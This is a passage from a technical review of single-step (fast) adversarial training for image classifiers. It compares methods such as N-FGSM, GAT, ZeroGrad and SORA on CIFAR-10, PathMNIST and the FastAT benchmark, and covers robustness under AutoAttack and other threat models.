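so each class counts in proportion to how far its probability has already moved. At the clean image this gradient is zero, and the attack therefore starts from random noise that moves each pixel up or down by a fixed amount.

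Suppose three classes have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 on the clean image, and the noise changes them to 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The first two terms of the loss raise the second class and lower the first. With λ = 10, the third term pushes the third class up equally strongly, because the noise raised its probability. The attack can therefore move the image toward a nearby boundary that it would not have found from the second-highest score alone.

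The attack in GAT is designed to increase the squared distance between the network's outputs for the clean and attacked images. GAT also adds this distance to the training loss, so that the network learns to give similar outputs for both.

In tests by de Jorge and colleagues at 8/255, GAT was 2.9 points more robust than N-FGSM but 3.8 points less accurate on clean images. In You and Lee's comparison, GAT's lead in robustness shrank from 5.9 points under PGD with restarts to 2.8 under AutoAttack, a stronger test (47.96% for GAT and 45.17% for N-FGSM). GAT took 2.5 times as long to train.

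GAT collapsed at perturbation budgets of 12/255 and above. When de Jorge and colleagues kept its penalty but used N-FGSM to produce the training examples, the network stayed stable up to 16/255 and reached 65.5% clean accuracy and 27.9% under PGD. NuAT, a later method with a different penalty on output changes, had 3.3% accuracy under PGD at 16/255 on its own and 29.2% with N-FGSM, though its clean accuracy with N-FGSM was only 52.8%. In both methods, the penalty raised robustness at moderate budgets, but preventing the collapse required stronger noise.

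### A quadratic upper bound on the loss

You and Lee keep the attack of an existing method and replace the loss on the attacked image. Let z be the vector of class scores, Δz its change under the attack, p the clean probabilities and e_y a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. Then

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ L(\theta,x,y)+(p-e_y)\cdot\Delta z+\tfrac14\|\Delta z\|_2^2$$

The bound holds because the second derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is at most ½ in any direction. Training minimises the right-hand side of the bound.

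Suppose there are two classes with clean scores of (1, 0), and the first is correct. The loss is 0.313. If an attack changes the scores to (0, 1), the loss rises to 1.313 and the bound is 1.351, so the two are close. They differ more if the attack fails and changes the scores to (2, −1), where the loss falls to 0.049 but the bound is 0.275. A network trained to minimize the bound therefore gains much less from making attacked images easier to classify than clean ones, which should in principle discourage the shortcut behind catastrophic overfitting. However, the bound applies only to the perturbation the attack found and gives no guarantee for a stronger one.

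The table shows the effect at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

| Training attack | Clean, usual loss | Clean, bound | AutoAttack, usual loss | AutoAttack, bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 84.32% | 71.13% | 43.34% | 38.48% |
| Kim et al. | 90.02% | 87.63% | 37.22% | 41.53% |
| GradAlign | 82.93% | 79.75% | 45.75% | 47.33% |
| N-FGSM | 81.21% | 80.76% | 45.17% | 47.00% |
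| PGD-10 | 81.53% | 80.24% | 48.33% | 49.91% |

Adding the bound to N-FGSM raises robustness by 1.8 points, lowers clean accuracy by less than half a point, and increases training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. With GradAlign, a version that gradually returns to the usual loss during training recovers some clean accuracy (81.83%) but lowers robustness by 0.6 points.

RS-FGSM got worse on both measures. You and Lee suggest that its perturbations are poor, so the bound smooths the loss in unhelpful places. Alternatively, the run may have collapsed early, which would have left them with an undertrained network because they kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under PGD-10. Its clean accuracy of 71.13% is almost identical to the 71.14% that Wong and colleagues got by stopping plain FGSM training just before it collapsed. A plot of accuracy by epoch would show whether the run collapsed.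 Because they selected checkpoints the same way for the other rows, those results cannot show whether the bound prevents collapse.

### Choosing how far to move

If a full step overshoots, a shorter one may work better. Kim et al. compute the RS-FGSM perturbation, then test the network at several points along it to choose the perturbation's size for each image. With three points, this takes about 1.5 times as much computation as FGSM.

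The method kept the highest clean accuracy of all the remedies, but its robustness fell steadily as the budget grew, from 33.0% at 8/255 to 1.9% at 16/255. This suggests that the perturbations it selects are often too small for the network to learn much from. Doubling the number of points did not prevent collapse at large budgets. de Jorge and colleagues then multiplied the RS-FGSM perturbation by a random factor between 0 and 1. Varying the size at random avoided collapse at every budget and gave more robustness than the search, without the extra passes.

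ZeroGrad (Golgooni et al., 2021) instead restricts which pixels the step moves. From a random start, it zeroes the gradient's smallest entries by magnitude and takes a signed step of 2ε on the rest. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, it zeroes the smallest 35%. Selecting these entries adds almost no computation to FGSM's two passes.

The earlier two-dimensional example shows why this can help. FGSM ended at a loss of −0.9 because the smaller gradient entry changed sign along the way. Leaving the second coordinate unchanged gives (1, 0) and a loss of 1, but reaching the maximum of 2.9 requires moving that coordinate in the direction opposite to FGSM's step. ZeroGrad prevents harmful changes but also useful ones, which may be why it falls behind at large budgets.

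The right share of the gradient for ZeroGrad to drop depends on the data and the network. De Jorge and colleagues tuned it for every perturbation budget. Teymourian and colleagues used the recommended value and saw ZeroGrad collapse on a WideResNet-28 at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0%, while N-FGSM reached 45.3%.

MultiGrad, from the same work as ZeroGrad, computes gradients from three random starts and changes only the pixels where all three agree. It needs less tuning and reached 43.9% on the WideResNet-28, but it takes twice the computation of FGSM and still collapsed in some runs at 14/255 and 16/255.

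Other methods set the step length from the gradient. ATAS, by Huang and co-authors in 2022, keeps a running average v of each image's squared gradient length and uses

$$\alpha=\frac{2c\,\varepsilon}{c+\sqrt v},\qquad c=0.01$$

An image with a tiny gradient gets a step of almost 2ε, while one with a large gradient gets a short step. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Teymourian and colleagues measured 87.3% clean accuracy but 37.3% under AutoAttack, about 5 points below RS-FGSM on the same network. A 2025 method by Zhao, Ding and co-authors sets the step for each image according to how similar the starting noise is to the gradient.

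### SORA's second-order step

The formula given earlier for the best length of a signed step, ‖g‖₁/|sᵀHs| with s the sign of the gradient g, needs the Hessian H, which would take far too long to compute. SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates the curvature from a second gradient, g′, at the attacked image. For a trial step of size α, g′ is about g + αHs, which gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-\dfrac{s\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

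In the two-dimensional example, a trial step of 1 leads to (1, 1), where the gradient is (−1, −1.9). The ratio in the denominator is −2.9/1.1, or about −2.64, so α* is 1/3.64 = 0.275. A step of this size lands exactly on the best point on the diagonal.

As with the warning measure described earlier, g′ comes from the backward pass that updates the weights. By then the batch is finished, so SORA uses the estimate for the next one:

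1. Add uniform noise between −ε and ε, and compute g and its sign.
2. For every pixel, draw a step length uniformly between 0 and α*.
3. Move each pixel by its step, clip only to valid pixel values, and train on the result.
4. Update a running average v of the ratio s·g′/‖g‖₁, and set the next α* to 0.02/(1 − v), but never above 2ε.

SORA makes two passes per batch, like FGSM. It relies on the loss having a similar shape across batches, which is reasonable for a collapse that affects nearly all images at once. Because the numerator is fixed at 0.02, the step at ε = 8/255 shrinks only when v falls below about 0.68.

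On CIFAR-10, that almost never happened. Teymourian and colleagues report that α* stayed at its maximum of 2ε except in a few early batches. A step drawn between 0 and 2ε is the same as a step of ε plus noise between −ε and ε. With the starting noise added, the total noise ranges from −2ε to 2ε, as in N-FGSM, though it falls more often near the middle and half of it comes after the gradient. SORA on CIFAR-10 is therefore close to N-FGSM, and so are its results:

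| Method, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 82.61% | 47.16% | 42.48% |
| N-FGSM | 79.05% | 48.73% | 43.95% |
| SORA | 79.90% | 48.64% | 43.83% |
| PGD-10 training | 79.37% | 50.60% | 46.15% |

The adaptive step matters more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which single-step training collapses more easily and α* changed throughout training. Removing the adaptive step size cut accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random step lengths changed it by only 0.2 points. In this test, adapting the step to the curvature improved accuracy far more than varying it at random, although Teymourian and colleagues stress variety as the cure for epsilon overfitting.

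### Settings for new data

A long search for settings that keep training stable uses up much of the time that a single step saves. To test how far tuning could help on PathMNIST, Teymourian and colleagues tried several settings for five rival methods at 8/255. The table gives the most robust result for each.

| Method | Settings tried | Clean | Under PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5 | 73.26% | 8.65% |
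| ZeroGrad | 5 | 88.32% | 16.42% |
| AAER | 10 | 82.26% | 32.58% |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 85.16% | 37.08% |
| ELLE | 6 | 77.70% | 44.21% |
| SORA | Usual settings | 84.69% | 45.56% |

On PathMNIST, N-FGSM did best with its step halved to 0.5ε. On CIFAR-10, the same change raised clean accuracy from 79.1% to 86.6% but lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. ELLE's best setting for PathMNIST also lowered its PGD-10 accuracy on CIFAR-10, by 4.4 points. SORA used the same settings on both data sets.

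PGD-10 is a more lenient test than AutoAttack here. N-FGSM with its default settings scored 18.8% under PGD-10 but 1.9% under AutoAttack, and SORA fell from 45.6% to 35.5%. The tuned competing methods might lose more or less than that, so the order near the top of the table is uncertain.

SORA also led on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet on which its developers did not tune it. It reached 57.3% clean accuracy and 18.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 49.4% and 15.5% for N-FGSM. Both comparisons come from SORA's developers. Independent tests on data outside the CIFAR family would show whether its fixed settings work there too.

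## How robust are single-step-trained networks today, and against which attacks?

On CIFAR-10, the best single-step methods are now within half a percentage point of multi-step training in accuracy under AutoAttack, and they take less than half as long to train. Their networks remain robust to attacks with more steps, but fall further behind PGD-trained networks as the perturbation budget grows. They are also vulnerable to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, probably because they are trained on a single ℓ∞ budget, as PGD-trained networks are.

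### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao reimplemented 21 training methods in a single codebase, so that the networks would differ only in how they were trained. Nineteen are low-compute methods, nearly all single-step, and the other two are PGD training with and without weight averaging. Every network is a ResNet-18 or, on Tiny-ImageNet, the similar PreActResNet-18. They ran each method three times, for 100 epochs per run, without extra images. Pan gives the perturbation budget as 8/255.

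The table shows mean accuracy under AutoAttack for 16 of the methods. Training times on CIFAR-100 were within about 10% of those on CIFAR-10.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes, CIFAR-10 | Minutes, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 117 | 476 |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 116 | 476 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 49 | 255 |
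| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 43 | 191 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 44 | 187 |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44% | 25.84% | 18.90% | 43 | 183 |
| GAT | 49.15% | 22.06% | 11.33% | 48 | 240 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 30 | 167 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 94 | 599 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 32 | 136 |
| ZeroGrad | 45.94% | 25.00% | 18.15% | 32 | 137 |
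| Free | 44.34% | 21.76% | 13.51% | 33 | 138 |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 32 | 135 |
| Kim et al. | 38.33% | 18.83% | 11.94% | 35 | 158 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 33 | 135 |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 49 | 321 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but the comparison depends on whether PGD uses weight averaging. On CIFAR-10, averaging raised PGD's accuracy by 6.2 points. Fifteen of the 19 low-compute methods beat PGD without averaging, and none beat PGD with it. Pan and Yao say that every method used averaging, yet they list PGD both with and without it. If the low-compute methods all used averaged weights, PGD with averaging is the fair comparison.

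LIET, which removes label information during training, trails PGD training in robust accuracy by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on CIFAR-100. It leads by 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, which is within the variation between runs. LIET trains 2.5 to 3 times faster than PGD, but its clean accuracy is lower by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 7.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI stays closer to PGD in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where it trails by 1.0 and 0.2 points. Under AutoAttack it trails by 0.6 and 0.2.

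NuAT ranks first among the low-compute methods on CIFAR-10 but last on CIFAR-100, although Pan and Yao describe the ranking of methods as broadly stable across data sets. NuAT's settings may explain the drop. Pan later used a similar penalty with a weight of 4.0 on CIFAR-10, found that the same weight ruined training on CIFAR-100, and got good results there with 1.25.

Pan also helped develop LIET, FGSM-UAP and two variants of FGSM-UAP, so the benchmark isn't fully independent of the methods near the top. The code is public, so other groups can check the results.

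### How many runs collapsed?

The benchmark paper reports averages and standard deviations but not how many runs collapsed. Pan later found 11 collapsed runs in the released training curves for CIFAR-10 and at least nine for CIFAR-100. Each data set had 63 runs (three for each of 21 methods), so if the curves cover them all, about one in six runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed.

Most of these collapses barely show in the table because Pan and Yao kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. Plain FGSM collapsed in all three of Pan's own runs under the same protocol, yet its benchmark accuracy is 37.28% with a standard deviation of 0.30. A developer who kept the final weights would often get a network with no robustness.

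Choosing checkpoints by PGD-10 accuracy can also select a network that fails under AutoAttack. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 25.27, as it would if two runs scored near 47% and one near 3%. Under PGD-10, the mean was 50.74% and the standard deviation 3.46, so every run must have scored above 46%, including the one that failed under AutoAttack.

Pan lists a mean of 8.74% and a standard deviation of 11.65 on Tiny-ImageNet for N-AAER, which adds the AAER penalty to N-FGSM. At least one N-AAER run must have ended at about 2% or lower.

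### Catching up with PGD on CIFAR-100

Pan's own method, which resets the weights to their average after robustness drops, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any low-compute method on all three data sets.

| Data set | Pan's method | Best other low-compute method | PGD, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.45% | 50.10% (NuAT) | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.15% | 26.64% (LIET) | 26.90% |
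| Tiny-ImageNet | 20.47% | 19.88% (LIET) | 19.77% |

A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with about two hours for PGD training and 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods. It takes longer than the two-pass methods because it adds a third forward pass to compute the scores for the clean images. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 79.7%, 2.7 points below PGD training.

The reset never triggered on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet, so it cannot explain the lead on those data sets. The lead came from two penalties on the difference between clean and attacked scores, and Pan chose their weights separately for each data set. He appears to have compared settings by the same AutoAttack accuracy that he reports, which would favour his method slightly. This bias matters for the 0.25-point lead on CIFAR-100, but probably less for the 0.7-point lead on Tiny-ImageNet.

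The PGD reference also lacks these penalties. You and Lee's bound on the loss improved PGD-10 training about as much as it improved N-FGSM, so multi-step training might benefit from Pan's penalties too. His results show that a single-step recipe can match standard PGD training, but extra attack steps may still be useful.

### Fine-tuning a network that is already robust

FGSM training is much more stable when the network starts out robust. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, took transformers adversarially trained on ImageNet with ε = 4/255 and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a new task). They used either PGD-7 or FGSM without a random start or regulariser.

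The table shows each run's highest accuracy under PGD-10 on Caltech256, a set of object photographs. Linear probing trains only the network's final layer.

| ε (0–255 scale) | All weights, PGD | All weights, FGSM | Linear probing, PGD | Linear probing, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.21% | 72.61% | 80.17% | 80.17% |
| 4 | 64.52% | 63.64% | 71.41% | 71.30% |
| 8 | 50.42% | 50.13% | 53.43% | 52.30% |
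| 12 | 40.90% | 37.67% | – | – |
| 16 | 34.45% | 24.45% | 31.07% | 27.23% |
| 24 | 2.94% | 9.10% | 17.84% | 11.94% |
| 32 | – | – | 10.88% | 5.01% |

When all the weights were trained, FGSM was stable at ε = 8 and began to collapse at 12. Two methods that train only a small share of the weights stayed stable at larger ε. Adapter, which inserts small new layers, was stable up to 12, and BitFit, which changes only the constants added inside each layer, was stable up to 16. Linear probing never collapsed, but at ε = 32 its robustness was too low to be useful.

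Zhao and Bagchi suggest that limiting which weights can change prevents the network from reaching the degenerate minima that Tramèr and colleagues described. This makes sense for linear probing, which can only reweight features that were already robust. It does not explain why training all the weights is stable at ε = 8. The robust starting point is a more likely reason for that stability.

Across five data sets and four ways of fine-tuning a Swin transformer, FGSM was on average 0.39 points less robust than PGD at ε = 4 and 1.39 points less robust at ε = 8. It was slightly more accurate on clean images and took a quarter of the time. AutoAttack gave similar results on two of the data sets:

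| Data set | PGD, ε = 4 | FGSM, ε = 4 | PGD, ε = 8 | FGSM, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Dogs | 49.7% | 49.6% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Oxford Flowers | 58.6% | 58.1% | 41.5% | 41.1% |

Random starts and GradAlign, two remedies for catastrophic overfitting, did not improve robustness on Caltech256 at ε = 8. FGSM averaged 53.28% accuracy under PGD-10 with random starts and 53.68% without them. GradAlign also averaged 53.68% but took 51% longer.

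For comparison, Zhao and Bagchi trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech256 with FGSM at ε = 8, and it ended with almost no robustness to PGD. That run differs from the others in both architecture and starting weights, although Zhao and Bagchi cite other studies in which transformers trained from scratch also collapsed. Fine-tuning the same transformer from non-robust ImageNet weights would show how much of the stability comes from robust pre-training. The reported times exclude that pre-training, so the fourfold time saving applies only to someone who can download a robust network.

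### More steps and other losses

Adding steps to the attack no longer defeats a single-step network that has not collapsed. On CIFAR-10, increasing the PGD attack from 10 to 50 steps lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for FGSM-PGI, 0.7 for LIET and 0.9 for PGD training with averaged weights.

Changing the attack's loss lowers accuracy more. Croce and Hein list the accuracy left by each of AutoAttack's component attacks. One of these, the score-ratio attack, also targets particular wrong classes. The table compares two networks trained with the low-compute methods RS-FGSM and Free to three trained with PGD, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

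| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Score ratio | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM | 83.34% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
| Free | 86.11% | 43.66% | 41.64% | 43.44% | 51.95% | 41.47% |
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| PGD (Engstrom et al.) | 87.03% | 51.72% | 49.32% | 49.81% | 58.12% | 49.25% |
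| PGD, early stopping (Rice et al.) | 85.34% | 57.00% | 53.43% | 53.83% | 61.37% | 53.42% |

Switching the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the score ratio lowered accuracy by 2.7 points for RS-FGSM and by 0.5, 2.4 and 3.6 points for the PGD networks. Accuracy under the cross-entropy attack therefore overestimates robustness for both kinds of training.

The newer single-step methods do slightly worse than PGD on this measure. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 6.0 points between PGD-50 and AutoAttack for LIET, 5.9 for FGSM-PGI and 5.3 for N-FGSM, compared with 3.7 for PGD with averaged weights. LIET was more accurate than PGD training under PGD-50 (55.97% to 54.17%) but less accurate under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, the drops were nearly the same, at 6.6 points for LIET and 6.4 for PGD.

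Some methods show a much larger drop in accuracy under AutoAttack. The method of Kim et al. kept 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50 but only 38.33% under AutoAttack. One of the networks from *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, which also trains on a single step, had 59.09% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack and 29.35% under AutoAttack. A high PGD score is therefore weak evidence that a new single-step method is robust.

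Single-step and multi-step networks may also fail on much the same images. Pan ranked 500 images by whether networks still classified them correctly under AutoAttack. The rankings agreed closely among 16 networks that had not collapsed, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.39 for a collapsed network. But ranking the images by how hard they are without an attack gives a correlation of 0.79, so most of the agreement comes from some images being hard for any classifier.

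### Larger perturbation budgets

The gap in robustness between single-step and multi-step training is clearest at large perturbation budgets. In de Jorge and colleagues' comparison, N-FGSM's robust accuracy was about 6% lower than PGD-10's at 8/255 and 14% lower at 16/255, although neither method collapsed.

Zhao and Bagchi found the same pattern in linear probing. FGSM reached 98% of PGD's robust accuracy at ε = 8, 88% at 16 and 46% at 32. These runs never collapsed either, so more stable training would not close the gap. Zhao and Bagchi attribute it to the attack itself. As ε grew, FGSM's perturbations aligned less with PGD-7's and achieved a smaller share of PGD-7's increase in loss.

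PGD training can also fail at large budgets. When Zhao and Bagchi fine-tuned all the weights at ε = 24, neither method found a useful solution.

### Query-based and transferred attacks

On CIFAR-10, Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses only the network's scores, left nearly the same accuracy on the RS-FGSM network (53.32%) as on that of Mądry and colleagues (53.10%). The gradient attacks left both networks with much lower accuracy.

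On MNIST at ε = 0.3, Square Attack was stronger than the gradient attacks. It lowered the RS-FGSM network's accuracy to 83.07% and the PGD network's to 88.56%, while the best gradient attack lowered them to 86.34% and 90.57%. A black-box attack that beats white-box attacks is a sign of masked gradients, but this sign appears in both the RS-FGSM and PGD networks. Square Attack was the strongest single attack on eight of the nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested, so the masking seems to come from the data set or its large perturbation budget, although the RS-FGSM network is also less robust overall.

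Most evidence on transferred attacks is old, and the FastAT Benchmark does not include them. Such attacks should be weaker than white-box ones if a network's gradients are reliable, so good AutoAttack results suggest but do not prove that a network resists them. On the RobustBench leaderboard, a network with a neural differential equation in its final stage kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adding perturbations transferred from a related network lowered this to 64.20%. The best single-step networks could be tested in a similar way with existing methods.

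### Attacks with ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets

Training on an ℓ∞ budget leaves many ℓ2 perturbations uncovered. The usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, and an attacker could use all of it to change one pixel value by about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. An ℓ1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, also allows large changes to a few pixels. Multi-step PGD training on the ℓ∞ budget never includes such perturbations either, so this weakness comes from the choice of budget rather than from single-step training.

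Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks together covers ℓ2 attacks as well, at least for a linear classifier. Suppose the true class leads by m on some image. An attack with an ℓ∞ budget of a can lower the lead by at most a‖w‖₁, and one with an ℓ1 budget of b can lower it by at most b‖w‖_∞. If the classifier resists both, each of these is smaller than m. Since ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁‖w‖_∞,

$$\sqrt{ab}\,\|w\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{a\|w\|_1 \cdot b\|w\|_\infty} \;<\; m$$

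so the classifier also resists any ℓ2 perturbation of length √(ab). With a = 8/255, an ℓ1 budget of 8 is enough to cover an ℓ2 length of 0.5.

Deep networks appear to behave similarly. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (2021) examines training that attacks each image under all three norms and keeps the attack with the highest loss. The ℓ∞ attack produced the highest loss most often, the ℓ1 attack three to four times less often, and the ℓ2 attack almost never.

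This geometry does not show whether single-step networks have an additional weakness under ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) provides the closest evidence, using a 20-step ℓ2 attack to compare networks trained with one PGD step and with seven. The one-step networks were more accurate at small attack budgets and the seven-step networks at large ones. Higher clean accuracy would explain the one-step lead, since accuracy at a budget of zero is clean accuracy. The seven-step lead matches what happens under ℓ∞ attacks.

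Broader tests have so far focused on multi-step training. For example, *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which measures robustness against many kinds of attack, uses 20 attack steps for all the networks it trains itself.

### SIM and eFGSM under these standards

Neither SIM nor eFGSM is among the 21 methods in the FastAT Benchmark or on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 leaderboards. Liu and colleagues posted the SIM preprint in February 2020, a month before Croce and Hein posted AutoAttack, so they could not have tested SIM against it.

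The benchmarked method most similar to SIM and eFGSM is FGSM-PGI, which also reuses earlier perturbations. However, much of its robustness comes from a penalty that SIM and eFGSM lack, so its result is weak evidence about theirs. The published accuracies are 43.69% for SIM under a 20-step BIM attack and 46.06% for eFGSM under adaptive PGD, and these are upper bounds on their accuracy under a stronger attack. Even if AutoAttack did not lower them, both would be below N-FGSM's 47.77%, though the networks differ. Running SIM in the benchmark would require realigning its stored perturbations, because Pan and Yao crop and flip the training images.

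### The best networks on RobustBench

The most robust networks are far ahead of any single-step result, mainly because they are larger and train on more images. The leading CIFAR-10 entry in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench had 73.71% robust accuracy. The table uses RobustBench's best known figure for each entry, which can be lower than AutoAttack's. In a WideResNet's name, the first number is its depth and the second is how many times wider it is than a basic network.

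| Network | Extra training images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million synthetic | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 85.71% | 52.48% |
| ResNet-18, Pan's method (not on the leaderboard) | None | 79.7% | 50.45% |
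| PreActResNet-18, GradAlign | None | 79.84% | 43.93% |
| PreActResNet-18, RS-FGSM | None | 83.34% | 43.21% |

The MeanSparse network once appeared to lead, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered this to 73.10%. Croce and colleagues invite such attacks so that developers do not tailor their defences to AutoAttack.

Pan's method is 23 points behind the leader but only 2 points behind the best ResNet-18 trained without extra images. Its clean accuracy is 6 points lower than that network's. The three entries trained with 100 million synthetic images come from the same paper, and their robust accuracy rose by 7.6 points from the smallest network to the largest. Extra data raised robust accuracy by a similar amount, from 57.14% to 65.87%, in two other entries that share a method and the WideResNet-70-16 architecture.

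CIFAR-100 shows the same pattern. The leading entry on RobustBench reaches 42.66% with a WideResNet-70-16 and 50 million synthetic images, while the best ResNet-18 without extra images reaches 27.67%, half a point above Pan's 27.15%. On ImageNet, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report 71.54% under AutoAttack in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, and they also credit larger networks and synthetic data for the result.

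Some of the gain from synthetic images may not be real robustness. Pan, Tang and colleagues argue in *Rethinking RobustBench* that large synthetic training sets can closely resemble the test images, which would inflate the scores.

RobustBench marks three CIFAR-10 entries as fast adversarial training, and none of them uses extra data. Their low rankings therefore do not show how well a single-step method would do with a large network and millions of synthetic images. A faster attack would also save the most computation at that scale.
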